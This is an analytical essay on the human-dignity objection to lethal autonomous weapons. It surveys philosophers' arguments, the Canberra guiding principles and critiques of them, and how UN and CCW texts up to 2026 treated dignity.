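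The appeal to convention meets one part of Kahn's test, because if people regard death by machine as uniquely contemptuous, autonomous weapons have a property that torpedoes lack, however similar the engineering. But conventions change, so this property cannot make such killings permanently inconsistent with dignity. On this view, if an army used the weapons until everyone was accustomed to them, the killings would no longer be wrong. The survey is also weak evidence of what people find disrespectful, since respondents may simply fear that the machines will malfunction.

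### The right that soldiers give up

Jenkins and Purves later joined Michael Skerker in proposing a difference that they think Sparrow missed. The argument of Skerker and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

1. Enemy soldiers can kill each other without wronging each other because each has ceded to the other side the right not to be targeted.
2. People can cede this right only to beings that can bear duties, which requires an appreciation of the value of human life.
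3. Machines lack this appreciation, because they have no sense of their own mortality and no projects that matter to them.
4. A soldier who has permission to kill cannot pass it on to a machine.
5. So an officer who sends an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers wrongs them.

No soldier literally signs such an agreement. The paper treats it as part of the role that volunteers accept when they enlist, and leaves aside the harder case of conscripts, who make up much of many armies. It supports the fourth step with everyday comparisons. A client who lets an accountant see her financial papers has not given the accountant permission to send them to another firm, and an executive cannot hand over a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter.

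This argument distinguishes cruise missiles from autonomous weapons. A missile officer on a submarine never sees the victims, but he, not the missile, chooses the target, and he can grasp the seriousness of what he is doing. Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and feels no negative emotions. The argument escapes this objection because Skerker and colleagues require only that a soldier be capable of acting for moral reasons, however seldom he does.

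Their argument does not cover every autonomous weapon. They grant that an unsophisticated one is merely the means by which its user kills, which presumably exempts the Mk 46 and the Harop, and perhaps any drone with simple recognition software. On their view, a weapon wrongs the people it kills only if it is sophisticated enough to do the targeting itself but still cannot bear duties. They defend this middle category by distinguishing kinds of mistake. A machine, they argue, could avoid misidentifying targets or reacting too slowly and still be unable to make moral judgments. That is plausible, but it oddly implies that engineers who improve a weapon until it recognises surrender and spares the wounded may turn a permissible tool into something that wrongs everyone it kills.

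The comparison with the accountant is also of limited help. The client might object if her papers went to another firm, but she would probably not mind if the accountant ran them through software. The two sides disagree about whether an autonomous weapon is more like the firm or the software.

The property is not unique to machines either, since the paper's reasoning also implies that armies of children or of sadistic sociopaths are wrong. This only slightly weakens the argument, because states already forbid the recruitment of young children, and a practice can be wrong even if the same wrong occurs with other kinds of weapon.

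### Whether safer machines can show respect

Scharre has called the dignity objection an "almost bizarre critique", because soldiers have never recognised an enemy's right to a dignified death. Anthony Pfaff, a retired US Army colonel who teaches ethics at the Army War College, thinks this misses the point. In *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, a 2019 essay for The Strategy Bridge, he argues that the concern is about what moral agents owe each other, regardless of how the victim dies. He compares the weapon to a machine that passes judgment on defendants. Such a machine might weigh more evidence than a human judge could, but it could not find a reason for mercy by imagining itself in the defendant's place.

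Pfaff then argues that safer machines can meet the concern. He relies on the political theorist Arthur Applbaum's principle that if a rule sometimes benefits a person and never disadvantages them, those who follow it can be understood to act for that person's sake. If autonomous weapons are more precise than soldiers and never kill out of rage or fatigue, using them puts nobody at greater risk. So their use can express respect even though no human chose the target.

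This argument works better for civilians than for the soldiers whom the weapons attack. A machine that recognises combatants more accurately and never gets tired may well kill more of them. Its use makes those soldiers worse off, so Applbaum's principle no longer applies to them. Yet the dignity objection is meant to protect lawful targets as well as bystanders.

Kahn avoids the problem by ranking violations. He defines basic dignity in terms of people's fundamental ability to direct their own lives, which torture and slavery attack. Expressions of contempt violate dignity less urgently. He imagines an officer who must capture a position in a just war. The only available soldiers would probably attack civilians, whereas very advanced autonomous weapons would reliably distinguish civilians from combatants. Kahn thinks the officer may use the weapons even if using them expresses contempt for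 the enemy, because protecting the civilians' basic dignity comes first.

He does not need the comparison argument for this, since he can grant that death by machine is worse in one respect than death by rifle. But if soldiers would protect civilians just as well, the contempt could be decisive. Kahn accepts that the weapons would then be impermissible in many situations. In 2022 he wrote that there were few if any settings where autonomous weapons could be expected to tell civilians from combatants better than well-trained soldiers.

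### Killing by things that are not conscious

Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, considers whether the difference lies in consciousness. A future machine might deliberate about how to preserve human life, and even risk its own destruction to do so, but it would feel nothing about the people it killed. Haiden suggests that critics who call the machines mindless are really objecting to this lack of feeling. He then examines four arguments that such a killing violates dignity and finds that none shows that it necessarily does.

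One worry is that commanders who can kill by pressing a button may come to think of their enemies as vermin. Haiden replies that this is speculation about human attitudes, and that institutions could counteract them by counting the deaths and making commanders justify them. Another worry is that victims cannot plead with a machine, but engineers could program one to stop when people throw down their weapons, and it might respond more reliably than a frightened soldier. A further worry is that machines deprive their users of moral choice, but users still choose whether to launch them.

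Haiden takes more seriously the charge that killing with autonomous weapons expresses disrespect. Suppose a newspaper sends someone with no appreciation of music to review a piano concert. Even if the review is fair, the pianist has some reason to feel slighted. But the pianist might also be glad to get a widely read review. Haiden concludes that the message of such an act depends on which aspect people emphasise.

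Consciousness separates the machine from the dog and the mercenary, which some other proposals fail to do, but not from a torpedo or a bullet, which also feel nothing. A defender has to add that the autonomous weapon decides to kill and the torpedo does not, and so has to say when a tool begins to decide, a problem Skerker and colleagues also face. The loss of human decisions may also be a separate complaint from the one about dignity. Leveringhaus (2022) lists the replacement of human agency with artificial agency separately, and someone could regret that replacement without believing that the victim's worth had been denied.

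### If accepted weapons violate dignity too

A defender of the dignity objection who cannot find a difference may still deny that accepted weapons respect dignity. Sparrow notes that many people already feel uneasy about anonymous killing at long range, especially by landmines and improvised bombs. The comparison with autonomous weapons might make people more uncomfortable with these older weapons rather than less uncomfortable with the new ones. Long acceptance does not prove that a way of killing respects dignity. Air forces on both sides bombed whole cities in the Second World War, but a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions now forbids treating a city as a single target.

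This reply makes the objection apply to accepted weapons too. If a death violates dignity whenever nobody has considered the particular victim, most deaths from artillery violate it. Haiden, citing Horowitz, mentions the view that most deaths at human hands in war are just as undignified as death by robot. In his targeting post, Baker suspected some participants in the debate of a "contingent pacifism" that really challenges the right of armies to use force at all.

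A defender of the dignity objection can resist that conclusion by treating the violation of dignity as a serious wrong that necessity sometimes excuses. An army under bombardment may have no way to stop the enemy's guns except with artillery, but an army that can control its weapons remotely does not need their autonomous mode. This argument would justify restricting autonomous weapons but not artillery, though the same excuse would cover autonomous weapons whenever jamming cut the remote link.

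The law already forbids one way of causing a harm while allowing others. A 1995 protocol to the CCW bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, although shell fragments, which also blind soldiers, remain legal. States gave up those lasers before their armies depended on them. They would be far less willing to accept a rule that condemned every weapon whose user does not know exactly whom it will kill, because it would cover the homing torpedoes their navies have depended on for decades.

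## How scholars and states have treated dignity as a ground for a ban

Few writers have responded to Baker's argument about dignity by name. His 2018 essay appeared as a short piece in an online strategy journal, and philosophers had already been debating dignity and autonomous weapons elsewhere for years. Several reached similar or opposite conclusions, apparently without referring to him.

Polity, the publisher of the 2022 book, promotes it with endorsements from Martin Cook, who taught military ethics at the US Naval War College, and David Whetham, who teaches it at King's College London. The endorsements show that two prominent people in Baker's field think well of the book, but they are not reviews and don't establish whether its treatment of dignity is sound.

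The nearest thing to a published exchange concerns a document that Baker helped to produce.

### The Canberra principles

In April 2019 a group of ethicists, international lawyers, technologists and military practitioners met in Canberra to discuss how armed forces should use autonomous weapons. They agreed to leave aside whether anyone should have such weapons. By August they had a list of six principles, which appeared in 2020 with a companion paper in E-International Relations, a website for academic writing on world politics.

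The Canberra group took its method from the Montreux Document of 2008, which deals with private military companies. Diplomatic efforts had failed to produce a ban on such companies, so the Swiss government and the ICRC brought states and experts together and excluded the question of whether hiring the companies was legitimate or wise. The resulting document restates existing law and lists good practices for governments that hire them. It is not a treaty, but it has become influential. The group called this route "an imperfect approach in an imperfect world" and proposed it for autonomous weapons if the Geneva talks stalled.

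According to E-International Relations' *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS*, the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for obeying it. People who build and deploy the weapons must account for effects they could reasonably foresee. The weapons belong within the ordinary chain of command, and autonomy should give commanders more control over outcomes. The limits on use depend on context, and missions that pose a greater risk to civilians require more recent approval from a more senior officer.

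The principles do not mention dignity. They are a fair sample of the pragmatic rules Baker asked for in 2018, and they do little for a soldier who is a lawful target. Under the fourth, a good reason for autonomy is that "other forms of control are denied", as when jamming cuts the link to an operator. Someone who accepts the dignity objection would want the weapon to stop attacking people at that point.

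### Chengeta's reply

Thompson Chengeta answered the group on the same website in *A Critique of the Canberra Guiding Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020). Chengeta is an international lawyer who, like Baker, has served on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons. The reply addresses "Peter Lee et al" and mentions neither Baker nor the 2018 essay.

Chengeta thinks the Montreux method fails for autonomous weapons. Governments could put off deciding whether to approve of mercenaries because mercenaries can obey the law of armed conflict either way. But part of the dispute over autonomous weapons is whether some are inherently unlawful. If they are, nobody can legitimately use them, so governments cannot put off deciding whether they are legal. Chengeta also rejects the claim that it is a mistake even to speak of delegating responsibility to machines.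 He argues that people can wrongly hand a task to something incapable of doing it, so he would prefer the principle to be that they should not.

This also challenges Baker's pragmatism. People who think an autonomous weapon wrongs everyone it kills will see the Canberra principles much as they would see guidance on how to use poison gas humanely, which nobody would write. But nearly every state has joined a treaty against chemical weapons, whereas no treaty forbids autonomous ones. Some armies will use autonomous weapons while governments argue, and guidance could save civilians even if it remains unsettled whether the soldiers who die have suffered a further wrong.

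Chengeta also wants a separate principle on ethics, because he expects ethics to play a fundamental role in whatever states decide. At the end of the critique he warns that "unbridled autonomy" in a weapon's most important functions would lead to violations of human dignity, among other things. He does not argue for this, and he mentions dignity in the same phrase as the rights of protected persons, a legal category that includes civilians and prisoners, so it is unclear whether he also means the dignity of soldiers who are lawful targets.

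Chengeta makes a stronger objection to Baker with a distinction he takes from the international panel, between control through how people use a weapon and control through how engineers design it. He wants a minimum standard for the design. Like a ban on possession, such a standard would largely avoid Baker's problem, because government lawyers could check whether a weapon met it before the weapon entered service. But Baker's optionally autonomous aircraft might pass the check, because an operator can control it, so the standard would also have to cover what the aircraft can do in autonomous mode.

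### Three verdicts on dignity as a basis for policy

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two political scientists working in Germany, hold nearly the opposite view to Baker's. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* (2019), they advise campaigners to stop leading with the claim that these weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Like Scharre, they worry that better technology will undercut that claim. They think an argument from dignity would still hold.

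Rosert and Sauer ask which argument will last, while Baker asks which rule states will keep. One can agree with both by campaigning on dignity and then drafting a rule about human control. However, the reason behind a rule matters when governments ask for exceptions. A government might want permission to switch a weapon to autonomous mode whenever jamming cuts its link to the operator, provided that no civilians are nearby. If the rule exists to protect civilians, it is hard to see why anyone should refuse. Protecting the dignity of soldiers would be an obvious reason to refuse, which is the best case for keeping dignity in the argument even if it never appears in the rule.

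Sharkey supports a ban but would not rest it mainly on dignity. In the 2019 article, Sharkey accepts that autonomous weapons can be said to offend against dignity in several ways, but points out that other weapons, technologies and practices can too. Baker raised a similar comparison without developing it. The article appeared within months of his essay, so the two probably arrived at the comparison separately. Sharkey recommends combining several kinds of objection and finds some stronger than the dignity objection, including the danger that the weapons would destabilise relations between states and make war more likely.

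That danger complicates Rosert and Sauer's advice, because it would also remain if targeting improved. A government that can attack without risking its own soldiers may be quicker to start a war, however accurate its weapons are. So campaigners who want an argument that would still hold if the software got better don't have to rely on dignity. Unlike the dignity argument, though, the argument about war depends on a prediction.

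Maciej Zając, a Polish philosopher, is more sceptical. In *No Right to Mercy* (2020), he finds only one argument from dignity that does not reduce to some other complaint, which is that a machine cannot show mercy to a person it may lawfully kill. He considers this too weak to justify a global ban, because mercy is a gift and an enemy soldier who is still fighting has no right to it. Heyns's German pilot is admirable because nobody could have demanded that he spare the bomber. A world without such acts would be worse, but that does not mean each soldier killed without a chance of mercy has been wronged.

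Zając reaches a policy position close to Baker's, but for a different reason. He doubts that there is a violation, rather than that one could be detected. If Zając is right, sealed records and inspections would not be enough to defend the dignity objection, because even reliable evidence that a machine made the decision would not be evidence of a serious wrong.

### Dignity in the official texts

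States have mostly written about ethics in general terms. The United Nations (2025) recorded that the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. The group worked from a draft that its chair kept revising. The word "dignity" does not appear in the version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). One operative paragraph calls on states to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" within a responsible chain of command. Another repeats the Martens clause, which dates from 1899 and keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case.

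A lawyer could try to read dignity into the Martens clause, which has the advantage of covering combatants. But the clause is very general, and states can accept it while still rejecting the dignity objection.

The draft also calls for human judgement and control, as Asaro and Heyns did, but the stated purpose is to make sure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. That reason for keeping a human involved would disappear if a machine could comply just as well on its own. Campaigners had asked for "meaningful" control, but the draft calls for "context-appropriate" control. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the experts' final session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

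The UN General Assembly, whose resolutions do not bind states, has said just as little about dignity. Its resolution of 1 December 2025, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, mentions ethical perspectives once in the preamble and once in the operative paragraphs, both times in a list with legal, security and other perspectives. Dignity appears in neither place. The preamble, however, affirms that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons alongside the law of armed conflict. This lends some support to Heyns, who bases his argument on a human right to dignity. It is also broader than the first Canberra principle, which Chengeta had criticised for mentioning only the law of armed conflict.

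In 2021 the ICRC recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, partly on ethical grounds. The experts' draft of July 2026 contained no such prohibition, and the ICRC proposed adding one in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The new paragraph would forbid states to develop or use systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target descriptions represent people in some other way. The ICRC still refers to ethical concerns in general, but the specific reasons it now gives are practical. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on the wounded and on soldiers trying to surrender. It also fears that police would adopt them and that armed groups or criminals would obtain them.

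A government with a machine that reliably recognises surrender could dispute the first of these reasons, the weakness Rosert and Sauer warned about. The proposed rule is also narrower than the dignity objection. The ICRC would still permit autonomous attacks on tanks and warships, even though no human considers the deaths of the crews. But because the rule covers development as well as use, it partly answers Baker's complaint about invisibility.

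The moral language is stronger in speeches. In June 2024, Pope Francis told G7 leaders that human dignity depends on proper human control over the choices of AI programs, and urged them to ban lethal autonomous weapons. In August 2026, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC appealed for new rules and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", as quoted in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

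### What states agreed in 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Shortly before, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that their working definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on a weapon's intended purpose or primary function. On this reading, a drone that can switch to autonomous operation counts as an autonomous weapon even while an operator is flying it. Outsiders would therefore not need to know the drone's mode to know that the rules on autonomous weapons cover it, but they would still struggle to tell whether an army had followed those rules in a particular attack.

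The agreement commits states to very little. In the same transcript, the Turkish delegation joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and that its references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a meeting held a week later to prepare for the CCW's review conference. Austria complained there that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Delegations that wanted a weaker text probably did not add a reference to dignity.

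By August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' work, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed negotiations before the review conference in November. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a proposal, and Russia blocked this one, according to Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026). The parties settled for working on a possible accord until 2028, without committing to make it binding (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

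Baker could point out that states have avoided dignity in these texts, much as he would have expected. The deadlock gives him less support, because the experts' draft rested on the law of armed conflict, the kind of foundation he prefers, and Russia still would not negotiate a treaty from it. At the September meeting, its delegate reported seeing no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions on any grounds. Leaving dignity out may have helped the experts agree on a report, since a text that forbade machines to target people would probably have failed. But that prohibition would have met the same resistance if its supporters had defended it only as a way to protect civilians.
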